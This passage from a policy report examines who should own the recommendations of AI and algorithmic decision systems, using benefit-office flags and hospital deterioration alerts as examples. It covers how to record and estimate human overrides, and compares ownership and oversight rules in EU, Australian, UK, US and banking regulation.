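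Tinkoff and colleagues compared 92 "high performers" with 1,429 others. Respondents from the high performers credited AI with at least 5 percent of earnings and with significant value. They were twice as likely to say that senior leaders showed real commitment to AI projects and that the organisation had a defined way of measuring the projects' effects. But the high performers were also more than twice as likely to spend over 15 percent of their technology budget on AI. Nearly three quarters had fundamentally redesigned how work was done, compared with a quarter of the others.

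The groups differ in so many ways that the survey can't isolate the effect of responsibility. A company with plenty of money might buy better systems, appoint somebody to run them and redesign the work, and any of these could explain its success. The causation could also run the other way, since senior leaders have good reason to attach themselves to a project that is already going well. The same respondent usually reported both the practices and the results, so an optimistic executive might overstate both.

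MIT NANDA makes the strongest claim, that success depends less on resources than on spreading authority while keeping "clear ownership". Its main supporting evidence is that about two thirds of tools developed with outside partners reached deployment, compared with a third of those built internally. That comparison doesn't measure whether anyone owned the outputs. MIT NANDA also warns that companies that choose partners may differ in other ways, such as technical ability.

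### How informal overrides could help a flawed system spread

Informal overrides might also have the opposite effect and help keep a bad system in use. Suppose Amir had not been part of the pilot in Ruth's office. Of the 100 flags a week, 20 are wrong, and experienced caseworkers quietly correct 18 of those. An evaluator who checks the final decisions finds only two mistakes and concludes that the system works.

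The region extends the system to the other 29 offices, where caseworkers are busier and less experienced and catch only 5 of the 20 wrong flags. Each office now makes 15 wrong decisions a week, or 435 across the 29 offices. Based on the pilot, the region would have expected 58.

Whether bypassing stalls a system or helps it spread may therefore depend on how good the recommendations are and on what managers look at.

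| | Managers look at usage | Managers look at results |
|---|---|---|
| Good recommendations that staff bypass | The system seems popular and spreads, with little benefit | Results disappoint, and the system stalls |
| Bad recommendations that staff quietly correct | The system seems popular and spreads | Results look good, and the system spreads |

Only one of the four combinations leads to a stall, but the table leaves out the time that quiet corrections take. A manager who expected the system to save 200 hours a month and found that it saved none might cancel it, even if every decision was right.

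A telecoms company expanded its use of a sales algorithm because it seemed popular, when account managers were only pretending to use it. The case shows that a system can spread more easily when staff hide that they aren't using it, but it doesn't show that the algorithm was bad. Legal requirements can also keep an unused system in place, as with Pennsylvania's sentencing tool.

The OECD warns that where governments monitor AI poorly, "disproven approaches may be scaled up inappropriately", but does not link this to overrides. McKinsey's surveys are consistent with systems spreading without much benefit. The share of organisations extending AI rose from 38 to 44 percent, while the share reporting any effect on earnings stayed at about 37 percent. However, the benefits may take longer to arrive.

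Outsiders often helped to expose the problems in systems that public bodies cancelled after implementation. Of these 31 cases, 17 involved critical media coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or legal challenge. But two of the worst cases suggest that flawed systems can survive without staff hiding the faults. Australia's automated debt scheme, known as robodebt, ran for nearly four years, and a fraud detection system in Michigan also continued for years, even though reviews, press reports and legal challenges had already made the harm public in both cases.

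The German state of Baden-Württemberg was more careful with its trial of PRECOBS, a system for predicting crime. It invited outside researchers to review the system, and their findings informed its decision not to continue. A reviewer of the benefits pilot could keep quiet corrections from hiding errors by saving each flag before a caseworker touched the claim, then investigating a random sample. The sample would show that about 20 in every 100 flags were wrong, no matter how many of them Ruth and her colleagues had corrected.

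## Who should own a recommendation, and what the owner must do

Choosing an owner is harder in a hospital than in Ruth's benefits office because more professions are involved and a patient can die if staff ignore a warning.

Suppose a hospital buys a system that scores every ward patient's risk of deteriorating enough to need intensive care. When the score passes a threshold, the nurse gets an alert that a doctor should see the patient within 30 minutes. Tomás, a night nurse, looks after a woman with heart failure. Her blood pressure is normally about 90/50, which would be worrying in most patients, so the alert fires every night. Tomás presses "doctor informed" and texts the doctor on call that there is no need to come.

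Ward staff also work around such systems in practice. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on monitoring devices, found mostly negative effects of alerts in 30 of the 48 studies that examined them. Staff sometimes deliberately disabled alarms that had exhausted them.

### The user who decides the case

Tomás may seem the obvious owner because he is at the bedside, knows the patient and signs the record. Many clinicians would agree. Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson (2025), in *The 'Wild West' of Medicine*, interviewed 22 people from 15 institutions about AI in radiology, half of them in the US and half in the UK. Eight were radiologists and eight were radiation oncologists or medical physicists. Almost all said that the clinician using an AI device is ultimately responsible for what happens to the patient, usually meaning whoever had signed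 the report or acted on it. Some gave legal liability as the reason, while others mentioned professional duty or suppliers' unwillingness to accept responsibility.

But a nurse who is responsible for a patient does not control the alert. Tomás can decide what to do about this woman tonight, but he can't change the threshold, and tomorrow another nurse will get the same alert. Ganesh and colleagues warn that this could put clinicians in a "moral crumple zone", where they are blamed for failures they had little control over.

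People who have the power to disagree with a recommendation may still not use it. *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare* (2024) reports interviews about AI that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. Clinicians worried that junior colleagues would not feel confident overruling it, and one asked who would then be responsible.

A recommendation can also have several users. A UK radiologist told Ganesh and colleagues about cases where AI reported bleeding in the brain, a radiologist found none, and the treating doctor had seen the AI result. In one case, the treating doctor insisted that the radiologist ring a specialist at another hospital in the middle of the night. Making all the users jointly responsible may be no better. *Mobilisation Alarm Use in Hospitals and Alignment With Person‐Centred Practice*, a study of alarms used to prevent falls,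 found no formal procedure for who set or removed them. Staff commonly gave low priority to alarms outside their own section of the ward.

### The manager of the service

The head of the medical wards knows the work and can change both the alert and how staff respond to it. A case at the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, shows why that is useful. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 1,500 pop-up alerts there in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*. One alert warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions did not match their infection. Overrides of this alert rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site.

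A technical group found no errors in the alert's logic. The team learned more from interviews with clinical staff and managers. The organisation had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, which changed the precautions patients needed. The alert was also originally meant for infection control administrators, but a later change sent it to bedside nurses, who thought the task was outside their job. The team recommended sending it only to the administrators, without interrupting anyone.

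The main objection to making the manager the owner is a conflict of interest. A ward manager whose bonus depends on response times might prefer alerts that staff can close quickly. The manager is also unlikely to understand the model, and the same alert may run on surgical wards that somebody else manages. A head of medicine could therefore own the alert only if they had the right to instruct the technical team and an agreement with the head of surgery.

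### The technical team or the supplier

The people who maintain the system can change it. A supplier also receives reports from many hospitals, so it may spot a problem affecting heart failure patients long before any one ward has seen enough of them to notice it.

*How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) reports interviews with 16 radiologists, ten in Europe and six in the US. They generally thought suppliers and healthcare providers should share responsibility for monitoring AI. Several wanted providers to do most of it because providers owe patients a duty of care, and one said suppliers could not be left "to mark their own homework". Another radiologist's supplier had neither suggested how to monitor the AI nor set up a way to send feedback. The interviewer worked for a radiology AI company at the time and already knew nine of the participants,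 so some may have softened their criticism.

Technical staff may also use the wrong measure of success. Tomás's alert fires as designed, because the woman's blood pressure is below the limit. It would therefore have counted as a success at the Boston hospital that Khan and Schnipper studied.

### A committee

One person is unlikely to know enough about nursing, statistics and patient safety. A committee can bring that knowledge together and weigh the danger of missing a dying patient against the burden of waking doctors unnecessarily.

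On paper, the most popular answer is that a multidisciplinary body should own the recommendation. Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, reviewed 19 frameworks for governing AI in healthcare, and all of them emphasised such bodies. But the agreement is mostly among people who write frameworks, since only six of the frameworks came from primary studies and 17 scored 3 or less out of 7 for how well they addressed putting their advice into practice.

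*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports who was accountable for evaluating predictive AI at US hospitals that used it in 2024. The most common answer was a dedicated committee or task force (66 percent), followed by department leaders (60 percent), a committee for clinical decision support (56 percent), a senior executive (55 percent) and IT staff (41 percent). Three quarters of hospitals gave more than one answer, and a quarter gave four. Only 3 percent chose none of these. The survey covered only who evaluates the models, which is one part of ownership, so a hospital could give four answers and still have nobody for staff to call about a recommendation.

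Committees are also slow, as the monthly meetings in Boston showed. A committee may not know that an alert exists. Mayo's expert panel had more than thirty members, and they were unfamiliar with the isolation alert.

A strict committee may encourage people to bypass it. Ganesh and colleagues interviewed a clinician whose committee rarely rejected proposals for AI tools, partly because it worried that people would "find ways to go around it" if it said no too forcefully. The clinician was talking about acquiring tools, but a nurse whose objections a committee always rejects might react the same way. A hospital could avoid some of the delay by letting the chair change an alert between meetings, which would make the chair the owner and the committee advisers.

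### Separate owners for separate stages

The four answers so far assume that one person or group should do everything. Hill (2026) argues in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* that different roles may be responsible for commissioning a system, maintaining the evidence for it, approving its use and acting on its output. People should answer for a decision in proportion to their influence and control over it. In the example, the chief medical officer would answer for buying the system, the data team for checking its accuracy, the head of the wards for using it there, and Tomás for what he does at the bedside.

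Some hospitals already divide the work in a similar way. *Data Analytics and Administrative Decision-Making in Nursing Management* describes a patient deterioration alert in 21 hospitals run by Kaiser Permanente, a US healthcare organisation. A remote team of nurses monitors the alerts continuously, while rapid response teams deal with the patients. This division doesn't determine who can change the alert threshold.

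The danger arises between stages, where important caveats can be lost as information passes from one person to the next. Hill's own term for this is "qualification attrition". Suppose the supplier reports that the alert is accurate for patients whose usual blood pressure is in the normal range. The data team's summary says it is accurate, and the slide shown to the head of the wards says it is validated. Each summary seemed reasonable to its writer, but the caveat Tomás needed is gone. If he complains, each owner can send him to another. Hill's paper is conceptual, so it does not measure how often this happens.

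In a radiology study by Ganesh and colleagues, clinicians agreed about responsibility for patients but not about who should monitor the software. Some wanted individual departments to do it, while others preferred a central NHS body or an independent third party. A UK scientist saw little point in planning the monitoring until people agreed whose responsibility it was.

Volunteers, including medical students and trainee doctors who would soon leave, did much of the governance work that got done. One of the radiologists in the study by Chow and colleagues had received neither pay nor recognised time for this work. Ten of the 16 were not monitoring AI at all, mainly because their projects were still at an early stage of validation. Both studies recruited people with an interest in AI, so other hospitals may be less well organised.

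| Possible owner of the alert | Can staff name the person? | Does the person answer for it? | Can they change or withdraw it? | Do they have the knowledge and time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User (Tomás) | Yes, but the name changes every shift | Only for his own patients | No | Knows the patients but not the system |
| Head of the wards | Yes | Yes, to the hospital's board | Only with a right to instruct the technical team | Knows the work, but needs technical help and protected time |
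| Technical team or supplier | Often only a help desk | To the hospital, but rarely to ward staff | Yes | Knows the system but not the wards |
| Committee | Only if it names its chair | As a group | Yes, but slowly | Has the knowledge, but meets once a month |
| Separate owners for each stage | Yes, if somebody publishes a list | Each for one stage | Each for one part | Yes for each stage, but nobody for the whole |

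Each of the five options needs some extra arrangement to pass all four tests. The most promising combination is probably to keep separate owners for the stages but give one of them, the head of the wards, the power to pause the alert and require answers from the others. An analyst could spend a day a week on the technical work. This suggestion is based on reasoning from the four tests, since no published trial appears to have compared different kinds of owner.

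### Owning a whole system or a batch of decisions

Suppose the alert fires 2,000 times a month and a proper review of each one takes 15 minutes. Reviewing them all would take 500 hours a month, the work of about three full-time employees. The head of the wards cannot do that much work, and signing every alert unread would be only a formality.

Hill argues that when a system makes routine decisions automatically, an executive may already have exercised authority by approving its objectives, thresholds and permissions. The executive must then govern that policy and its exceptions, but need not approve each transaction. By the same reasoning, the head of the wards could own a month's alerts as a batch. The head would set the threshold, check a random sample, and pause the alert if more than a stated share of the sample were wrong.

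Radiologists may face the same choice on a larger scale. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) compares three visions of the profession in 2035. In the first, radiologists are accountable for the AI used across all diagnostic services. In the second, AI drafts the reports and radiologists sign them, which makes them legally accountable for each one. In the third, AI reads routine scans by itself and humans audit the results. The first and third are closer to owning a batch. The second needs a person to check every report, or radiologists will be signing for checks that nobody made.

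A batch of alerts can have an acceptable overall error rate even when most of the alerts for one group of patients are wrong. Suppose the owner has agreed to tolerate an error rate of 20 percent, and 300 of the 2,000 alerts, or 15 percent, are wrong. If 180 of those wrong alerts are among the 200 for heart failure patients, then 90 percent of that group's alerts are wrong, compared with about 7 percent of the rest. The owner therefore needs a limit for each important group as well as an overall one.

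Owning the batch also doesn't replace responsibility for the individual case. If the woman with heart failure deteriorates one night, her family will want to know why nobody came, and a monthly error rate won't be an answer. Tomás and the doctor will still have to explain what they did, and the head of the wards will have to explain why the alert had become so easy to ignore.

### Six duties, in order

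An owner should first publish their contact details. The alert could show the owner's name and telephone number, with a deputy for nights and holidays. Somebody has to keep these details current. *More of a digital age* describes cancer clinics where patients report symptoms remotely and the software alerts a nurse. Managers had to add and remove staff by hand, and the software kept producing alerts for patients who were not linked to any active staff account. It would be safer to attach ownership to a post that the hospital must fill, and to update the name whenever someone new takes the post.

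The second duty is to answer objections by a deadline, such as the end of the shift if patients could be in danger and five working days otherwise. The owner can reject an objection but must give a reason. In the study by Chow and colleagues, some departments let radiologists report AI errors through a form opened with a QR code. Local AI leads had time in their job plans to review the reports, tell colleagues what was causing the errors and pass the information to the supplier. One radiologist had learned that people report more when they hear what happened to their earlier reports, and otherwise go back to their old routine. That is one person's experience, and the study did not compare reporting with and without replies.

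Third, the owner should make sure staff can record an override and the reason for it in a few seconds. The record should keep the original alert alongside what the person did. *Artificial intelligence–enabled nursing surveillance for pediatric cancer immunotherapy* proposes giving every alert a status: acknowledged, assessed, escalated, resolved, or deferred with a rationale. Tomás could then enter "assessed, usual blood pressure for this patient", which is true, instead of the misleading "doctor informed". The paper also suggests tracking the share of alerts that nobody has closed. Its proposal has not been through a trial.

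Since some staff will still use the telephone, the fourth duty is to sample cases for overrides that nobody recorded.

Fifth, the owner must act on what the objections and samples reveal, which need not mean switching the alert off. Khan and Schnipper suggest that a clinician could permanently change the blood pressure limit for a patient with severe heart failure, which would solve Tomás's problem without affecting anyone else. The Boston hospital tests new alerts in "silent mode", running them in the background for up to about a month while the team sees how often they fire. An owner could test a new threshold the same way and check whether it would have missed any patients who deteriorated. If the alert is doing more harm than good in the meantime, the owner should withdraw it.

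The last duty is to review the alert by a fixed date. An information systems employee in Boston admitted that the team had "probably slacked a bit" on reviewing alerts after six months of use. At Mayo, people who proposed an alert had to report on its value within three months of launch, but workflows can change long after that, as the isolation alert showed. Al Wahsh and colleagues concluded that each alert needs an operational owner for as long as it is in use.

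An owner of many alerts could save time by starting with the few that are overridden most. At Mayo, 11 of about 1,500 alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Vanderbilt University Medical Center had a programme called Clickbusters to review and improve alerts. *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* describes its ten steps, which included examining the data and clinical evidence, discussing improvements with the people affected, and testing the changes.

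Missing a review date must also have a consequence, or reviews will slip. A minor reminder could switch off automatically if nobody reviews it in time. That would be dangerous for a deterioration alert, so the chief medical officer should instead be told of the missed review and can ask the owner why it happened.

### How to estimate the overrides nobody recorded

An owner can estimate how often staff informally override recommendations by investigating a random sample of the cases that look like agreement. Suppose staff record 100 overrides among the month's 2,000 alerts and enter "doctor informed" for the other 1,900. The owner picks 100 of those 1,900 at random and checks whether a doctor came, what the notes say and whether anyone changed the readings. Within a few days, while the nurse still remembers, the owner also asks her or him what happened.

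Suppose 12 of the 100 turn out to be informal overrides. If N is the number of alerts, r the number of recorded overrides, n the size of the sample and k the number of informal overrides found in it, then:

estimated informal overrides = (k / n) × (N − r) = (12 / 100) × 1,900 = 228

The hospital therefore had about 328 overrides but recorded fewer than a third of them. Logged agreement was 95 percent, while true agreement was about 84 percent.

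The estimate is rough because the sample is small. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share runs from about 7 to 20 percent, or about 130 to 380 informal overrides. A sample of 400 would roughly halve that range, but at 15 minutes a case it would take 100 hours instead of 25. The smaller sample would be enough for most purposes, since even 130 hidden overrides would be more than the number on record.

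The reviewers also have to decide what counts as an informal override. A doctor who didn't come may have been busy with a cardiac arrest, and a nurse may have pressed the button without reading the alert. Some overrides will leave no trace, and the nurse may not admit to them. If reviewers detect only 60 percent of informal overrides, the 12 they found imply 20 in the sample and 380 in the month.

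As with the benefits flags, the system must save each alert before anyone can edit the data. A nurse who expects an alert might also delay entering a low reading to prevent it. To detect this, the owner would have to sample some patients who had no alert.

Researchers have used similar methods to judge recorded overrides. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers two hospitals in Saudi Arabia where doctors had overridden 4.2 million drug alerts. In a pilot, 54 of 92 overrides (59 percent) were found to be appropriate. From this, the researchers calculated that a sample of 307 would give a confidence interval of about 53 to 64 percent. Two reviewers then judged each case independently and discussed their disagreements.

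Reviewers found 79.5 percent of the 307 sampled overrides appropriate, but that is not a reliable estimate for all 4.2 million. The sample contained similar numbers of most types of alert, although duplicate-drug warnings made up about 80 percent of all alerts. An owner who samples this way has to weight the results for each type by how common it is. The differences between types were more useful. Reviewers approved of 86.5 percent of the overrides of duplicate-drug alerts, but only 43.2 percent of those for new drug allergies. No published study appears to have used sampling to estimate how many overrides went unrecorded.

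### When reasons become meaningless clicks

The Saudi hospitals also show that requiring a reason can reveal little. Doctors had to choose a reason from a menu when they overrode an alert. In 43.3 percent of cases they chose "physician approved override", which only restates the override, and in 37.7 percent they chose the option for giving no reason. About four in five overrides therefore came with no explanation. Doctors used the free-text box for less than half a percent of overrides, and 68 percent of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

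Primary care doctors in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* gave more specific reasons for overriding warnings about drug interactions. The most common, at 43.9 percent, was that they would monitor the patient as recommended. They chose "other" for 98 of 496 overrides but explained only 18 of those. Reviewers judged 158 of the 496 overrides inappropriate, so an override can be wrong even when the stated reason looks sensible.

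Doctors may also avoid giving a reason by choosing an option that doesn't require one. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes a trial of blood pressure alerts for kidney patients in which doctors had to accept the alert, defer it, or explain why they were overriding it. They chose "remind me next visit" 182 times out of 1,243, which the researchers suggest may have been a workaround. Even when doctors accepted a recommended order, they signed it from the alert only about a third of the time, although some may have placed a similar order elsewhere.

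Still, some of the 98 comments that doctors typed in that trial would be valuable to an owner, though one was just "x". One doctor wrote "Not PCP", meaning the alert had reached someone other than the patient's primary care physician. Others mentioned dangerous reactions to the recommended drug.

A better menu would offer only reasons that lead the owner to do something different. For the deterioration alert, four might be enough. If the reading is normal for this patient, the owner sets a new limit for that patient; if the reading is wrong, the owner has the equipment checked; if the team is already treating the problem, the owner changes when the alert fires; and if the alert went to the wrong person, the owner corrects the staff list. The menu should also include "no time to explain", so that anyone in a hurry can answer truthfully. If that becomes the most common answer, the owner will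 know that the form or the workload is the problem.

The kidney trial comes closest to testing a requirement to give reasons, and its results were encouraging. Doctors who saw the alerts placed orders in line with the recommendation 49.9 percent of the time, compared with 34.6 percent in the control group, and their patients' blood pressure improved more. But doctors in the control group saw no alert, so the trial can't show how much the request for a reason contributed.

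### Whether records deter good judgement

A nurse who expects questions after every recorded override may avoid making them, as the Polish job counsellors seem to have done.

The owner can partly solve this by questioning staff about a random 5 percent of recorded overrides and 5 percent of entries marked "doctor informed". Tomás then faces the same chance of questions whichever button he presses. If the owner asked about every override and never about the other entries, recording an override honestly would always lead to an awkward conversation for him. The owner can still read all the recorded reasons to look for patterns, since that doesn't require questioning anyone.

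The patient's file has to name whoever made the override, because somebody may need to explain it later. But the monthly report to managers can group the reasons for overrides and leave out names. The hospital should also keep override counts out of staff appraisals. Otherwise, a nurse on a ward full of heart failure patients would look disobedient for making many correct overrides. No published trial appears to have tested whether these protections lead staff to record more overrides.

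### Owners who have a name but no power

The most serious objection is that naming an owner may create a new scapegoat. If the head of the wards has to ask three committees before changing the alert, the hospital has moved the moral crumple zone from Tomás to his manager. The manager might then defend the alert to avoid admitting a mistake, or discourage staff from putting objections in writing.

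Some of the medical physicists and radiation oncologists who spoke to Ganesh and colleagues were responsible for quality assurance, yet their hospitals overlooked them when introducing AI. A few said that if the hospital expected their advice on quality, it was only fair to involve them in buying the system too.

Hill's principle is that people should be accountable in proportion to their control. Before accepting the job, the head of the wards could therefore ask whether she could pause the alert tonight without anyone's permission. If she could not, the hospital should give her that power or name an owner who has it. It should also put in writing how many hours the owner has for the work and who must carry out the owner's technical instructions.

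Her accountability should match those powers. The board can fairly ask why an objection went unanswered for three weeks or why she missed a review, but it shouldn't blame her for a fault that the supplier concealed, or for one that went unrepaired because the finance director refused her request for funding. If she keeps a dated record of such requests, the board can see who turned them down.

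## What laws and official policies require

The law mostly doesn't give the head of the wards the powers she needs. Laws and official policies often require an organisation to name someone in connection with an AI system, but that person may have no power over its outputs, and few rules require staff to record their overrides.

A rule can appoint an overseer, who watches the system at work and steps in when an output looks wrong, or an owner, who has to justify the outputs afterwards. Ruth could be the overseer of her own flagged claims, but her office could appoint every caseworker as an overseer and still have nobody who owns the outputs.

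### Overseers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, and most systems that score creditworthiness. If Ruth's office were in the EU, its system would probably count as high-risk.

Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias and stop the system. They must also be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.

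Article 26 requires the deploying organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The organisation must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

These articles give an overseer real power over individual outputs, but Ruth's "disagree" button might be enough to provide that power. The duty to suspend the system falls on the office as an organisation, and the Act does not require the office to name an official to carry it out. The Act also does not require that anyone have the power to correct the misreading of back pay for all claims at once.

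High-risk systems must also log events automatically, and deploying organisations must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act does not explicitly require logs to show when a user rejected an output. For systems that identify people at a distance from biometric data such as their faces, two people must in most cases confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and the log must identify those two people.

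People affected by a high-risk decision will be able to ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. The explanation might not reveal that an input was invented, as one was in Daniel's file.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amendment that took effect on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the new date for systems like Ruth's as 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, the date is 2 August 2028. Nobody can yet audit whether organisations comply with Articles 14 and 26.

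### Named owners in Australia and the UK

Australia comes closest to requiring an owner for each system. The current version of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025 and covers most national government bodies. The agency's *Strategy and oversight* requirements give these bodies until 15 December 2026 to designate an "accountable use case owner" for every use of AI within the policy's scope.

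The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* requires the owner to assess the likely impact of the system, monitor and evaluate it regularly, and repeat the assessment when necessary. Each government body keeps a register with the owner's name and email address, and shares it with the agency every six months. For high-risk uses, the register must also give the dates of the last review and the next one.

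If Ruth worked under this policy, the owner's name would be in a register, but the standard does not require her office to show it to caseworkers. If she found the address and wrote about back pay, the owner would have no deadline for replying. The standard also does not explicitly give the owner power to change or withdraw an output. A government body can split accountability between its business and technology areas, and the owner can delegate the work.

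The owner answers for assessing and monitoring the system, which is different from answering for a decision. Separate guidance from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, *Human-centred values*, advises government bodies to ensure that either they or "the relevant decision-maker" remain accountable for a decision that involves AI. If the cleaner were paid late, that decision-maker might well be Ruth.

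Under the standard, owners should keep records that make it possible to trace decisions and changes in how people design, deploy and monitor the system. It does not mention users who disagree with an output.

The UK relies more on publication. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires government departments and some of the public bodies attached to them to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals directly with the public. The record identifies a senior responsible owner, usually by job title. It also describes how staff use the output, what training they receive and how people can appeal.

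Publishing a job title gives its holder no new powers. The record describes the review procedure in general and does not list individual overrides, so a department could truthfully write that a caseworker reviews every flag even if caseworkers settle half of them by telephone.

### A signature in US federal agencies

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB), requires US federal agencies to have safeguards for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies must presume that AI for detecting benefit fraud is high-impact if they use its output this way.

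Before deploying a high-impact system, an agency must assess its likely effects. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and the person who accepts the risk signs it. OMB encourages agencies to choose an official accountable for what the system is meant to achieve.

The signature shows who accepted the risk at the start. The memorandum does not require the signatory to answer users' objections later or to be personally able to withdraw an output. The agency as a whole must monitor the system, provide suitable human oversight, and stop using the system if it does not comply. The agency must also give users a way to submit feedback "where appropriate", but it has no duty to record overrides.

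Pilot projects are exempt from these requirements if they are small and short and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, although agencies must still apply the safeguards where practicable. The policy's definition of AI also excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so the policy probably would not have covered the Polish job centres' questionnaire, which gave fixed points for each answer.

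Agencies can also conclude that a system is not high-impact because a person makes the final decision. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), from the government's personnel office (OPM), discusses this and confirms that M-25-21 still takes precedence. But the agency must treat the system as high-impact if, in practice, officials formally approve its outputs without examining the evidence behind them.

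When a tool recommends which job applicants to select or reject, OPM expects the official to put an independent conclusion in the file if the tool is to stay out of the high-impact category. A reviewer who also had the tool's recommendation could compare the two, and any difference would amount to a recorded override. M-25-21 does not require this independent conclusion for systems that agencies accept are high-impact.

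Critics worry that tools outside the category can still have a lot of influence. In *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said that summaries and recommendations about a candidate would logically strongly influence the hiring decision, yet agencies need not apply the safeguards to them.

Some officials have broad powers over the rules for automated systems, but not over the systems' outputs. Under M-25-21, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system after a written risk assessment, but must renew the waiver every year and report it to OMB. A Department of Homeland Security directive that took effect in September 2026 goes further. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reports that the department's chief AI officer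 can waive any requirement in the directive, including its bans on certain uses. One critic called the provision a rule with "its own off switch", although waivers must be consistent with the law and government-wide policy.

### Banks and their models

Bank regulators have paid more attention to overrides than other authorities have. In the US, the main text was a 2011 letter, SR 11-7, which advised banks to examine why staff overrode a model, track how the overridden cases turned out, and treat a high override rate as a sign that the model might need revision. It also distinguished the people who own and use a model from those who check it.

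Regulators replaced that text on 17 April 2026, as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) announced. The OCC, which regulates national banks, did the same in *Model Risk Management* (2026) and also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring. The new guidance still recommends clear roles and responsibilities, but it sets no enforceable standards, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring it.

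This guidance therefore does not require US banks to name an owner, give that person any power or record overrides. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, and regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, a summary by the consultancy Patomak, adds that the regulators dropped their explicit expectations of bank boards. Many banks may keep their override reports anyway, because they help banks find faulty models.

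Under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, regulators approve the people in a bank's most senior roles, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks, issued a statement on managing model risk, SS1/23, that has been in effect since May 2024. It covers banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The regulator expects each of these banks to make a senior manager responsible for its overall system of managing model risk, and to assign owners to individual models. It also expects the bank to document and review "post-model adjustments", which include overrides of a model's output.

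The senior manager has the rank to get a bad model withdrawn, but is responsible for how the bank manages its models as a whole. A loan officer who objected to one rating would normally go to the model's owner, if they raised it with anyone.

The most precise rule on overrides is in the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation of 2013. Article 172 applies to banks that use their own credit ratings to calculate how much capital they need. These banks must document when staff may override "the inputs or outputs" of a rating and who can approve it. They must record each override and the person responsible, and analyse how loans with overridden ratings perform, including a separate analysis for each person who made overrides.

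That resembles the practice Berg and colleagues found at the European bank. But the loan officers there presented their changes as corrections, so a bank could document every override it knew about and still miss changes like theirs.

### Whether named owners exist in practice

Official reviews cover missing paperwork more than whether an owner can act. The UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the government had published only 33 algorithmic transparency records by January 2025. A department that has not published a record for a system may still have an owner for it, but the public cannot find out who that is.

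US agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply M-25-21's safeguards to high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and found that some had complied while a few appeared to have missed the deadline.

The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses. NASA said its only high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed that the independent review and monitoring procedures were unfinished. The Department of Energy relabelled two uses as not high-impact, which exempted them. These examples show whether agencies completed the forms, but not whether the people who signed them could withdraw a system or whether staff knew who those people were.

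The Small Business Administration had used machine learning to look for loan fraud since at least 2021 but did not comply with the law on disclosing AI uses until spring 2026, according to FedScoop's report on a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit. In an earlier review, GAO recommended that the Office of Management and Budget's guidance to agencies include identifying responsible AI officials.

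Australia's deadline for naming owners has not yet passed, so evidence from there concerns earlier arrangements. The Australian National Audit Office (2025), in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office*, found that the tax office's arrangements were only partly effective and that 74 percent of its AI models in use lacked a completed data ethics assessment. The Digital Transformation Agency has stated that each of its IT systems has an accountable owner and each of its AI uses has an executive sponsor, but no auditor's finding accompanies the statement.

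Banks and insurers are more likely to report that a named person is accountable for AI. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey of 118 firms, found that 84 percent said they had someone accountable for their approach to AI. But most firms listed three or more accountable people or bodies, and 46 percent said they only partly understood the AI they used. The 84 percent may also be an overstatement, because firms have a reason to tell their regulators that somebody is in charge.

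In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority used the UK regime to fine the former chief information officer of TSB, a British bank, £81,620. He had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that the bank properly supervised a supplier during a 2018 move to a new IT system, which left many customers unable to use their accounts. The new system was not designed to recommend decisions, but the case shows that a regulator can hold a named manager to account for a technical failure.

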